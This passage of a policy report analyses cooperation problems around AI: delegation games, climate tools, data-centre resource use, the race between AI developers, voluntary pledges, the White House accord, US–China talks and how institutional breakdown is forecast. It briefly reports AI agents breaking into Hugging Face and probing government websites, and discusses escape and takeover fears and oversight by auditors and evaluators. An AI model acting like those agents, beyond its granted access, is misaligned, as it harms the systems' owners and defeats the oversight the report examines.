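In another kind of experiment, people let software play for them. Elias Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) used a collective-risk game in which six people each receive 40 units and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes 120 in total, everyone keeps what they have left. If not, there is a 90 percent chance that everyone loses everything.

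A player who contributes a fair share of 20 keeps the other 20 if the group succeeds. If nobody contributes, each player has a 10 percent chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 on average. Everyone therefore does better if the group succeeds, but a player who sees the others holding back may stop contributing.

Groups succeeded more often when participants chose an artificial agent at the start to play the whole game for them. Delegation may have worked as a commitment, because people could not change their minds halfway through out of temptation or anger. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents. Participants also wrongly expected agents to contribute less than people, which could make them reluctant to cooperate with agents.

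This commitment would be much weaker between governments, which can replace an agent or change its instructions whenever they like. The game also has a known target, whereas real tipping points are uncertain. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found in 2012 that groups in a similar game usually avoided disaster when they knew the exact threshold, but failed when they knew only its range. Better climate models could in principle help by narrowing that range, although Barrett and Dannenberg later found that the remaining uncertainty has to be very small before people cooperate.

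All these games are useful for testing software before anyone relies on it. A company that plans to put the same agent in 10,000 homes should find out whether the agents drain a shared battery, which it can't learn by testing a single agent. The games can also show which rules help a given model. They can't predict how a fishing village or a climate treaty will fare, because the agents have no families to feed, courts to appeal to or voters to answer to. Gupta and colleagues also warn that some of the agents' cooperation may be recalled from training data, which includes writing about the tragedy of the commons.

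### AI in climate talks and policy design

Climate negotiations produce more documents and parallel meetings than a small delegation can follow. Climate Policy Radar, a non-profit, uses AI to make thousands of climate laws and policies searchable. NegotiateCOP, an app launched around the COP30 talks in 2025, helps smaller delegations work through official papers. Reliable summaries could help a delegation of four that has to follow ten sets of talks notice a change that harms its country in one of the six it can't attend.

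There is little evidence yet on whether AI tools for negotiators change what countries agree to. To measure a tool's effect, researchers would have to know what a delegation would have won without it. Simulations avoid this problem but are less realistic. In RICE-N, a model published in 2022, AI agents represent regions of the world that trade, invest and bargain over emissions. Researchers can use it to compare different rules for negotiation, but the results depend on their assumptions about what governments want.

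AI has contributed more clearly to research on which policies work. Annika Stechemesser and colleagues (2024) used machine learning to look for sudden falls in emissions across 41 countries and matched them with 1,500 climate policies. They found 63 cases of large reductions, most of which followed a combination of policies rather than a single one. A finance ministry could use these findings when it designs a carbon tax, though it would still have to persuade the people who would pay the tax.

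Richer countries could gain more from these tools than poorer ones. They can pay for stronger models and for experts who can spot errors, and they already have better data. When Max Callaghan and colleagues used AI to map about 100,000 studies of climate impacts in 2021, they found robust evidence twice as often in high-income countries as in low-income ones. A system trained on this research will have less information about the places that may need help most. In Anthropic's trading experiment, people with the weaker agent got worse prices without noticing, and a small delegation could have the same problem. Free tools narrow the gap in countries' ability to read documents, but a country's influence also depends on its money, markets and emissions, which AI does not equalise.

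### Data centres as users of shared resources

AI also consumes the resources it might help to manage. The IEA estimated in 2025 that data centres, including those that do no AI work, used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5 percent of the world's total, and projected that this would more than double by 2030. UNEP's methane models are small, so using them to monitor leaks takes little electricity. Most of the growth comes from much larger systems built for other purposes.

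The 1.5 percent share understates the problem because data centres cluster in a few places, where they share power lines and reserves with everyone nearby. PJM, the grid operator for about 65 million people in the eastern United States, buys generating capacity in advance through an auction. Its independent monitor estimated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of capacity for 2025–26. That is about $140 per person, although businesses pay part of it, and it can raise electricity bills even for households that never use the data centres.

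Texas paused grid approvals in August 2026. A pause postpones the decision about who should get the capacity, and meanwhile favours those who already have a connection. Suppose, for illustration, that a region has 5 gigawatts to spare and receives requests for 20. Serving applicants in order rewards companies that file early for projects they may never build. An auction gives the capacity to whoever can pay most, and an AI company may easily outbid a factory that employs more local people.

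Texas had already addressed some of this in 2025 with Senate Bill 6. Users who want 75 megawatts or more must pay at least $100,000 for a study of their connection and disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state, which discourages speculative applications. The grid operator can also cut off large new users in an emergency. If a grid is short of power for only 50 hours a year, a data centre that shuts down for those hours loses less than 1 percent of its running time, and the region can connect it without building a power plant to cover them.

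Water disputes are even more local. US data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres of water in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which is a small amount for the whole country. But if an aquifer gains 10 million litres a day and farmers already pump 9.5 million, a data centre that takes another 1 million will start to deplete it. Companies can use cooling systems that need less water, but these often use more electricity, which adds to demand on the grid.

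### Where more information would change the outcome

The value of better detection depends on what happens after an alert is sent. Suppose satellites find 80 percent of 1,000 large leaks, analysts attribute 90 percent of those to an operator, and 90 percent of the resulting alerts reach the right person. If 13 percent of the alerts that arrive get a response and half of the responses lead to a repair, companies fix about 42 leaks. The 13 percent is a real figure, and the other rates are assumptions. Perfect detection would raise the total to about 53, whereas a response rate of 80 percent, UNEP's goal for each country by 2030, would raise it to about 259.

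AI can still help with responses, for example by identifying which valve an operator should inspect. This help matters most where staff are willing but overstretched. The response rate rose from 1 to 12 percent in a year, which shows that attention and technical support can help. But it rose by only one more point over the next eight months, while the number of UNEP alerts grew from about 3,500 to more than 5,000.

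More alerts add little where the obstacle is money or will. Satellites easily detect gas flaring, the burning of unwanted gas at oil wells, and have tracked it for years. Yet companies flared 167 billion cubic metres in 2025, the most since 2019, according to World Bank figures in UA.News' *France proposes 2030 methane target for oil and gas sector*. Tracked funding for methane reductions fell from $7.7 billion in 2021 to $5.2 billion in 2023, about 4 percent of the estimated annual need. France proposed a target of near-zero methane emissions from oil and gas by 2030 at the COP31 talks in November 2026, but one observer expected only a general statement.

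Cheaper observation can also change what governments are willing to promise. A country may refuse strict limits if it won't be able to tell whether its rivals are keeping to them, and satellite data that anyone can check removes that reason for refusing. An oil-exporting country that expects to lose from the agreement even if everyone complies still has a reason to refuse.

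## Cooperation among companies and states on the risks of AI

The companies that build advanced AI face a collective action problem. Several of their leaders say development should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to a rival that doesn't, and a state that holds its companies back may lose military and economic power.

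### Two games that look alike

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to race or slow down. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The figures are invented.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B slows, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by slowing. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and 1 by slowing. A therefore races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Each ends up with 3, when both could have had 6 by slowing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the contribution game.

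Now suppose racing alone is worth only 4, because a system built in a hurry might escape its developer's control or cause an accident that leads to lawsuits.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 6, 6 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

A still races if it expects B to race. But if A is sure that B will slow, it does better by slowing too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. With these payoffs, A should slow if it thinks there is more than a 50 percent chance that B will.

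The first game needs enforcement. Proof that B has slowed only shows A that it can now get 8 by racing. Racing always gains A an extra 2, so the expected penalty for racing has to exceed 2.

In the second game, each side will slow without the threat of a penalty if it is confident enough that the other will too. If A thinks B is 40 percent likely to slow, and an inspector's report raises that estimate to 80 percent, A's best choice changes from racing to slowing. Confidence is harder to build in a larger group. If a company gains from slowing only when five rivals all slow, and each is independently 85 percent likely to do so, the chance that all five will is 44 percent.

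Which game the companies are playing depends partly on how long a lead lasts. If AI speeds up AI research enough, a small lead could grow by itself, and racing while others slow down would be worth more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that progress would keep accelerating without extra staff or computing power if each one-point rise in a common index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. It puts the actual figure at roughly 9 percent, though the figure has been rising. If that is right, a company that slows for a few weeks can probably still catch up. Faster progress also makes a serious accident more likely, which makes racing less worthwhile.

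### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is consistent with both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, because in each game the worst outcome for a company is to slow down while its rival races.

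In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They did not ask for a pause, but Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that they wanted the option to slow down later.

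Axios reported in August that OpenAI had stopped part of its training for two weeks. The Associated Press reported a broader pause in September, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, a condition that the company itself judges. Both pauses followed OpenAI's own failures, which suggests that racing harms the company that races.

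In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet.

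Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI also supported Amodei, but said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Such statements are weak evidence of which game the companies are playing, because in both games each developer prefers a general slowdown to a general race.

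Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes steps that Anthropic took on its own. The company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. It also set a 14-day wait after training before a new model that advances the frontier can help develop future models, except in safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

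A company that believed it was in the first game would have little reason to do this, unless it expected other gains, such as a better reputation or influence over a future law. Anthropic had also released new frontier models earlier that month, and both it and OpenAI said they meant to moderate the pace, not stop, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google may prefer to race whatever others do, or it may doubt that they will slow. The best test would be how a company behaves once it can confirm that its rivals have slowed, and no company has yet been in that position.

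### The White House accord and the talks with China

On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, set up an internal team to check that monitoring, work with an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, and it does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test models, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It also does not require signatories to slow AI development.

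The companies and Trump's AI task force set deadlines on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company is to form its team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing a deadline.

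The United States and China agreed in May to start talks on AI, and in September to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The announcement of the channel gave no starting date and did not define which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share (InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026)). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

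Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. But he also said that American companies had to keep their lead, and the US had further restricted China's access to advanced chips days before the summit (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The two governments are cooperating on accidents and military control, where either's mistakes could hurt the other, while still competing to build more capable AI.

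| Commitment | Who is bound | Who can check | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pausing policy | Anthropic, if it has a significant lead | Anthropic and its outside evaluators | Bad publicity; the company can also rewrite the policy |
| OpenAI's training pauses | OpenAI | Mainly OpenAI | No set penalty |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Its outside evaluators | Bad publicity |
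| White House accord | Six companies | An auditor that each company hires | No penalty |
| US–China incident channel | Both governments | No agreed inspector | No announced penalty |
| Human control of military AI | Both governments | No agreed inspector | No announced penalty |

American state law is stricter on transparency. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and the results of their evaluations, although New York's law takes effect only in January 2027. California can fine large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than a day's revenue for any of them. Neither law limits how fast a company may develop AI.

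### What verification would take

Outsiders can easily verify that a company has paused releases of AI models, because releases are public. Verifying a pause in research requires access to the company's computers, records and staff, because outsiders can't otherwise see whether it has stopped training a model or is using an unreleased one to build the next.

Embedded evaluators could provide that access. They could check the 14-day wait, for example, by comparing the date a model finished training with records of who used it and for what. Six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October with access similar to employees' (Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*). Amodei compares the arrangement to bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Those supervisors have legal powers,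 whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators and could ask them to leave.

Auditors also need independence. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, so an auditor that reports too many problems may lose a client. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for AI companies, includes a version in which a single auditor tests several developers' models and all the developers pause if any model fails. This would give companies the same information about one another, but an agreement between competitors to hold back products might break competition law. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

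Inspectors would also have to account for computing hardware, because a company could obey the rules in one data centre while training a forbidden model in another. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save a record of the model they are training, and that inspectors compare a sample of these records with the developer's account of its work. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

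If a forbidden project used 5 percent of a country's declared chips, a random check of 60 declared chips would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one that the project used. The check would find nothing if the project used undeclared chips. No international system for such checks exists for AI. American export controls give the US government some information about who buys advanced chips, but they are meant to keep chips from China, not to check whether either country has kept a promise.

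Limits on hardware also become less effective as software improves. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. If the same rate held for frontier models, a cap on chips would have to fall by more than half each year to keep capabilities from rising.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is an example of stronger verification. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy a whole class of missiles. Each could station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants to check vehicles leaving the gates. The treaty set no fine for a breach, so the main remedy was to withdraw. Inspections ended in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019.

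The White House accord binds companies instead of states, lets them choose who checks their compliance, and sets no penalty for breaking it. The US–China agreements bind states but have no inspectors. AI would be harder to inspect than missiles, because a missile has to leave the factory by road or rail, while a company can copy a model over a network.

### Arguments about slowing down

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". This is a strong argument against a long slowdown without China, but a weaker one against a short delay. Amodei estimates that the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of that length.

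Amodei wants to keep chip restrictions during a slowdown to protect America's lead. But China has little reason to accept an agreement that would keep it in second place, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. Countries could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade ban by joining the treaty, but under Amodei's plan China would still face chip restrictions if it joined the slowdown. The United States could promise to relax some of them in return for inspections, but it would then give up part of its lead.

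Supporters of voluntary pledges point out that companies can act at once, while legislation takes years. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the accord should give people more confidence in the technology. Amodei writes that good practices spread because companies compete for staff. When candidates tell a rival that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, the rival becomes more interested in adopting it. Voluntary pledges could be enough in an assurance game, provided that outsiders can check them. But Anthropic's change in February shows how easily a company can withdraw a promise when keeping it would hurt its competitive position.

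A law could bind every American developer, including those that have made no commitments. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei also wants legislation, covering risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that such legislation has a better chance once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could veto it. An American law also wouldn't bind Chinese companies, and a government that depends on AI companies may hesitate to punish them.

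Rules that AI companies propose may also protect them from competition. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for slowing it down. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, similarly objected that only large companies can afford the lawyers such rules require. California and New York try to spare small developers by limiting the main duties to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but startups say this doesn't free them from the burden (Lawfare).

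The objection that regulation favors large companies applies to some rules more than others. A $5 million audit takes 1 percent of revenue at a company that brings in $500 million, but only 0.01 percent at one that brings in $50 billion. A waiting period that applies only to frontier models has the opposite effect, because it delays the leaders and gives smaller rivals time to catch up. Legislators can therefore accept a company's warning about the AI race and still write the rules themselves, for example by charging the largest developers for audits and letting a public agency choose the auditors.

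## How the risk of institutional breakdown is assessed

Governments deciding whether to slow AI development, or how much to spend on protecting public services, need to estimate how likely institutions are to break down. Estimates differ widely, partly because people use words such as "collapse" for events as different as a benefits office taking a year to answer a letter, a president ignoring the courts, a civil war and the end of industrial society. These events have different causes, and researchers have good data on only some of them.

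### Four outcomes and how researchers measure them

| Outcome | Common measures | What the measures miss |
|---|---|---|
| Failing services | Waiting times, backlogs, error rates, surveys of users | People who gave up, and wrong decisions that nobody challenged |
| Democratic decline | Expert ratings of elections, courts, the press and legislatures | Whether public offices do their work, and why a score changed |
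| State failure | Counts of civil wars, coups and collapses of central authority | A slow loss of capacity without violence or a change of regime |
| Civilisational collapse | Comparisons with ancient societies | Nearly everything, because no modern case exists |

Poor public services and democratic decline are separate outcomes, and even a stable democracy can have very bad hospitals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that one outcome can lead to another, but that each step needs its own evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 50 percent chance of seriously damaging public services, that this damage has a 20 percent chance of causing democratic decline, that the decline has a 10 percent chance of causing state failure, and that state failure has a 5 percent chance of spreading into a permanent global collapse. The chance of the whole sequence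 is then 1 in 2,000. The total risk of collapse could be higher because other routes might lead there too, but strong evidence for the first step provides very little support for the last.

An office's own records, such as complaint counts, are the most direct measure of how well it delivers services. They can mislead, because complaints can fall when people give up or the office hides its failures. To compare countries, researchers often use the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, which combine surveys of firms, households and experts. In the traditional version, statisticians set the world average to zero every year, so if AI slowed every government by the same amount, no country's score would change.

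### What democracy scores can show

The largest source of democracy ratings is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg. More than 4,200 experts rate countries on over 600 features. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the quality of elections with civil liberties, the rule of law, and the power of courts and legislatures to restrain the government. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, and found that 44 countries were becoming more autocratic.

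V-Dem's ratings show a larger decline in democracy when countries are weighted by population. The level of democracy in the average country is back to where it was in 1995, 10 percent below its 2012 peak. The level for the average person is back to where it was in 1978, 30 percent below its 2003 peak, because India and other populous countries have become less democratic. V-Dem also recalculates its whole dataset every year, so a difference between scores in an old report and a new one may reflect a correction rather than a real change.

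Readers also can't always tell from a single score which institution weakened. The University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies with US decline unprecedented* reports that the US score fell by 24 percent in one year, moving the country from 20th to 51st place out of 179. But Nord and colleagues found that the ratings for elections stayed stable, while the rating for the legislature's power over the president fell by a third.

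Some political scientists doubt that democracy has declined globally. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at indicators more objective than expert ratings, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little evidence that the world had become less democratic over the previous decade. Expert ratings may have fallen because the experts became more pessimistic. However, rulers can also weaken courts and newspapers without affecting any of the indicators that Little and Meng used.

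Neither kind of measure identifies the effect of AI. The average country's score peaked ten years before ChatGPT appeared, so most of the decline has other causes. The V-Dem rating of territorial control that Songhori used doesn't help either, because it would not change if a tax office slowly lost its ability to collect taxes.

### A forecast from four facts about a country

Researchers forecast state failure long before language models existed. USIP, an American peace institute, says interest in statistical forecasts arose because country experts had failed to predict major crises. The best-known model came from a CIA-funded task force. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) lists 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003 in countries with more than 500,000 people. The list includes civil wars with at least 1,000 deaths, mass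 killings by governments, sudden moves from democracy to dictatorship, and collapses of central authority such as Somalia's. Episodes began in about 1.9 percent of country-years (one country observed for one year).

The researchers borrowed a method that doctors use to study rare diseases. They matched each of 117 countries that became unstable with three countries from the same region that stayed stable, and compared their circumstances two years before the trouble began. Four variables were enough to classify about 80 percent of both groups correctly:

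- The type of regime, which mattered most. The odds of instability were over 30 times as high in partial democracies with bitterly divided factions as in full autocracies.
- Infant mortality. A country with a high rate (at the 75th percentile) had nearly seven times the odds of one with a low rate (at the 25th).
- Armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries.
- Government discrimination against a minority.

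Income, inequality, ethnic diversity and oil exports added nothing useful once these four were in the model. A neural network, an early form of the technology behind today's AI, did not produce substantially better predictions either.

Goldstone and his co-authors then tested how well the model would have worked for an analyst using it from 1995 to 2004. For each year, they set the weights using only earlier data, ranked the world's countries by risk, and counted a place in the top fifth as a warning.

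| | Became unstable | Stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Warned (top fifth) | 18 | 233 |
| Not warned | 3 | 992 |

The model predicted 18 of 21 onsets, but only 7 percent of its warnings were correct. A government that sent peacekeepers after every warning would usually have sent them to a country that stayed stable. The table also shows why accuracy can be a poor measure for rare events. A model that never issued a warning would have been right in 98 percent of cases but would have missed all 21 onsets.

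The test was also not fully independent, because the researchers had chosen the four variables after studying data up to 2003, which included most of the onsets the model was then tested on. Only four of the 21 onsets were new to their dataset, and the model ranked three of those four in the top fifth.

Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, retested the model and found that its predictive power had peaked in exactly the years Goldstone and his co-authors used for their test. The model did relatively poorly afterwards, and the Arab uprisings of 2011 explained only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

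That finding is a reason for caution in using such models to judge the effects of AI. None of the four variables measures how much work public offices receive or how much a government depends on its workers. Infant mortality probably helps prediction because it reflects the general quality of government and living conditions. *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (Baillie, Howe and colleagues, 2021) also uses it as one of three predictors in its later models. If AI greatly improved medical advice without improving government, infant mortality would fall and so would the predicted risk, even if the state were no safer.

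Newer systems forecast violence in more detail. The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, uses machine learning to predict deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. According to PRIO (2025), it correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. Wars tend to continue from one year to the next, so repeating the previous year's list would also get many of them right. Sudden changes are harder to predict. The forecast of deaths in Sudan in 2026 more than doubled within a month as fighting there worsened. VIEWS helps aid agencies decide where to put food and staff, but it does not predict whether courts or tax offices will keep working.

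### Why a higher risk would take years to notice

If a country has a 2 percent chance of becoming unstable each year, which is close to the historical rate, its chance of becoming unstable at least once in ten years is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18 percent. If AI raised the yearly risk by half, to 3 percent, the ten-year chance would be 26 percent. That increase would be very harmful, but no one could detect it by observing a single country.

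Even with data from the whole world, a rise in the annual risk from 2 to 3 percent would be hard to detect within five years. Across 160 countries, a 2 percent risk produces 16 onsets in that time on average, and a 3 percent risk produces 24. Chance typically moves the first number up or down by about 4 (its standard deviation), so 24 is two standard deviations above 16, a gap that statisticians often treat as the minimum for a convincing result. If the risk had risen to 3 percent, the chance of 24 or more onsets in five years would be only about even. After ten years, the chance of a convincing result would be about three in four.

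The real wait would probably be longer, because the calculation assumes that countries become unstable independently, but wars and uprisings spread to neighbours. The underlying rate also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. Goldstone and colleagues counted 28 onsets of instability in the ten years to 1994 and 17 in the next nine, so the yearly rate fell by about a third around the end of the Cold War. A 50% rise in the 2030s might also be unrelated to AI.

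Governments therefore can't wait for state failures to increase before they act, or treat the lack of an increase as proof of safety. Backlogs, unpaid fines and uncollected taxes change sooner, and each country produces thousands of these observations a year, compared with one for state failure. They give better early warning that services are failing, although a country can have long backlogs for decades without collapsing.

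### Tainter on complexity

The most influential theory of larger-scale collapse comes from the anthropologist Joseph Tainter. *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) defines collapse as a rapid, substantial loss of an established level of complexity, meaning fewer specialised roles, less central control and less trade. Tainter argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, laws, armies and records that all take resources to maintain. The benefits of these additions are large at first but shrink as societies add more.

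For example, a state's first 100 tax inspectors might recover $50 million a year by auditing the biggest evaders. The next 100 might recover $15 million, and the 100 after that $5 million. If each group costs $10 million, the third loses money. Tainter thought a society becomes vulnerable when most of its institutions are in this position, because it has no reserves for the next invasion or drought, and its people start to see little point in supporting it.

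Tainter's main example was the western Roman Empire. Plunder had once paid for its conquests, but when expansion ended, the empire had to fund its army and administration from farming. By the 260s, emperors had reduced the coinage from nearly pure silver to a few percent silver. Later emperors enlarged the army and the bureaucracy and raised taxes to pay for them, until some peasants abandoned their land. He suggested that the collapse was a relief for many people, since they no longer had to pay for a state that gave them little in return.

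Critics object that the theory gives one cause for very different events. The geographer Karl Butzer argued in 2012 that historical collapses involved many interacting causes, including poor leadership, war and environmental stress. In *Questioning Collapse* (2010), Patricia McAnany, Norman Yoffee and other scholars emphasised how much survived. Maya cities emptied, but millions of Maya people live in Central America and Mexico today. The eastern half of the Roman Empire had similar institutions to the western half but lasted almost a thousand years longer. Tainter attributed this partly to its later success in simplifying its government.

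The theory's greatest weakness is that nobody has measured the return on complexity for a whole society. After a collapse, a historian can always conclude that returns had fallen too far, but no one can say in advance how far they must fall to cause one. Tainter also accepted that a new source of energy or an invention can make complexity worthwhile again.

AI might be such an invention, because it makes paperwork less work to produce and process. But governments may respond by creating more of it. If AI halves the work of applying each rule and legislators triple the number of rules, the total work rises by half. The theory gives no reason to expect one result over the other, so it is more useful as a question for governments to ask about each new layer of administration than as a forecast.

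### How strains could combine

The separate problems in public offices could reinforce one another. Suppose AI-written applications take up a tenth of a government's capacity. Services slow down, people trust the government less, and fewer of them pay their taxes and fines. The government then has less money for staff, which reduces its capacity further.

The strength of such a loop is the product of the strengths of its links. Cunningham and colleagues use the same mathematics to study whether AI research could speed itself up. The figures below are invented.

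| Link | Further loss for each 1 percent lost |
|---|---|
| Less capacity makes services worse | 1.2 percent |
| Worse services reduce trust | 0.8 percent |
| Lower trust reduces compliance | 0.9 percent |
| Less compliance reduces revenue and capacity | 0.7 percent |

Multiplying the four numbers gives about 0.6, so an initial loss of 10 percent causes a further loss of about 6 percent, then 3.7 percent, and so on. The losses level off at a total of 10/(1 − 0.6), or about 25 percent, which is two and a half times the initial loss.

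If the product reaches 1, the losses no longer shrink from one round to the next. This could happen if the first link rose from 1.2 to 2, which is plausible for an office with little spare capacity because its delays grow steeply. A surge that causes minor problems in one country could start a breakdown in another.

Weakening any one link reduces the total loss. For example, people who distrust the government still pay tax when employers deduct it from their wages. If this cut the third link from 0.9 to 0.3, the total loss would be about 12.5 percent instead of 25. Governments can also borrow to hire staff, put urgent cases first, or use AI to restore the lost capacity.

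In a democracy, voters can reverse the loop. Long waiting times often become an election issue, and the next government may give the service more money. Because free elections and a free press help stop poor services from getting steadily worse, the loop is more dangerous when services and democracy weaken together. This is an important reason to assess failing services separately from democratic decline.

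Evidence for the individual links varies in strength. The effect of a heavy load on delays is well understood. In surveys, people who trust their government tend to say they are more willing to pay tax, but these surveys can't show that losing trust makes people stop paying. Nobody has measured the whole loop for AI.

### Whether AI outruns institutions

The sociologist William Ogburn proposed in 1922 that laws and customs adapt to new technology only after a delay, which he called cultural lag. Many people who worry about AI think the delay is now too long. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The act was still being negotiated when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models, and it came into force only in August 2024. If an ability doubles every year and a law takes three years to write, the law will apply to systems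 eight times as capable as those that prompted it.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe this as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They point out that neither has an agreed unit of measurement. They caution that a growing gap does not prove that control has become inadequate, because existing safeguards may be stronger than needed, and that a gap that stays the same may already be unsafe.

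Advances in AI research also don't directly put pressure on institutions. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving AI software, from the broad ones that affect the wider economy. AI could get much better at the narrow abilities without improving much at the broad ones. They add that politics and regulation could slow the use of AI substantially even if research accelerated. Institutions that are slow to change often take longer to adopt AI as well.

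That reassurance applies only to AI that the institution chooses to use. Applicants, fraudsters and lobbyists can use AI without going through a procurement process. The lag is therefore most worrying where outsiders can send an institution more work, or find ways around its rules, before its staff can respond. It matters less for decisions that officials can delegate to AI at their own pace.

### Five scenarios for the next few years

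Writers on AI and institutions describe several futures, which differ less in the short term than their conclusions suggest.

| Scenario | What it predicts for the next few years | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual loss of human influence | Elections continue and services may improve, but AI does more of the work of government and the economy | Theory, and comparisons with states that live on oil |
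| Concentrated power | A few leaders or companies control the strongest systems, and a seizure of power could come with little warning | Reasoning about how many people a coup needs |
| Weakened state | Private groups adopt AI faster than governments, and backlogs, fraud and unpaid taxes grow | Theory, and early reports of strain on services |
| Reactive adaptation | Surges and scandals keep occurring, and governments respond with fees, limits and new rules | How governments handled earlier surges |
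| AI as normal technology | Organisations adopt AI slowly and unevenly, and people supervise it | The history of electricity and other technologies |

The last scenario comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their category of "normal" technology includes inventions as important as electricity. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products, and argue that adoption takes decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of instructing and supervising AI. They recommend that governments prepare to withstand many kinds of harm rather than adopt drastic measures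 against one predicted catastrophe.

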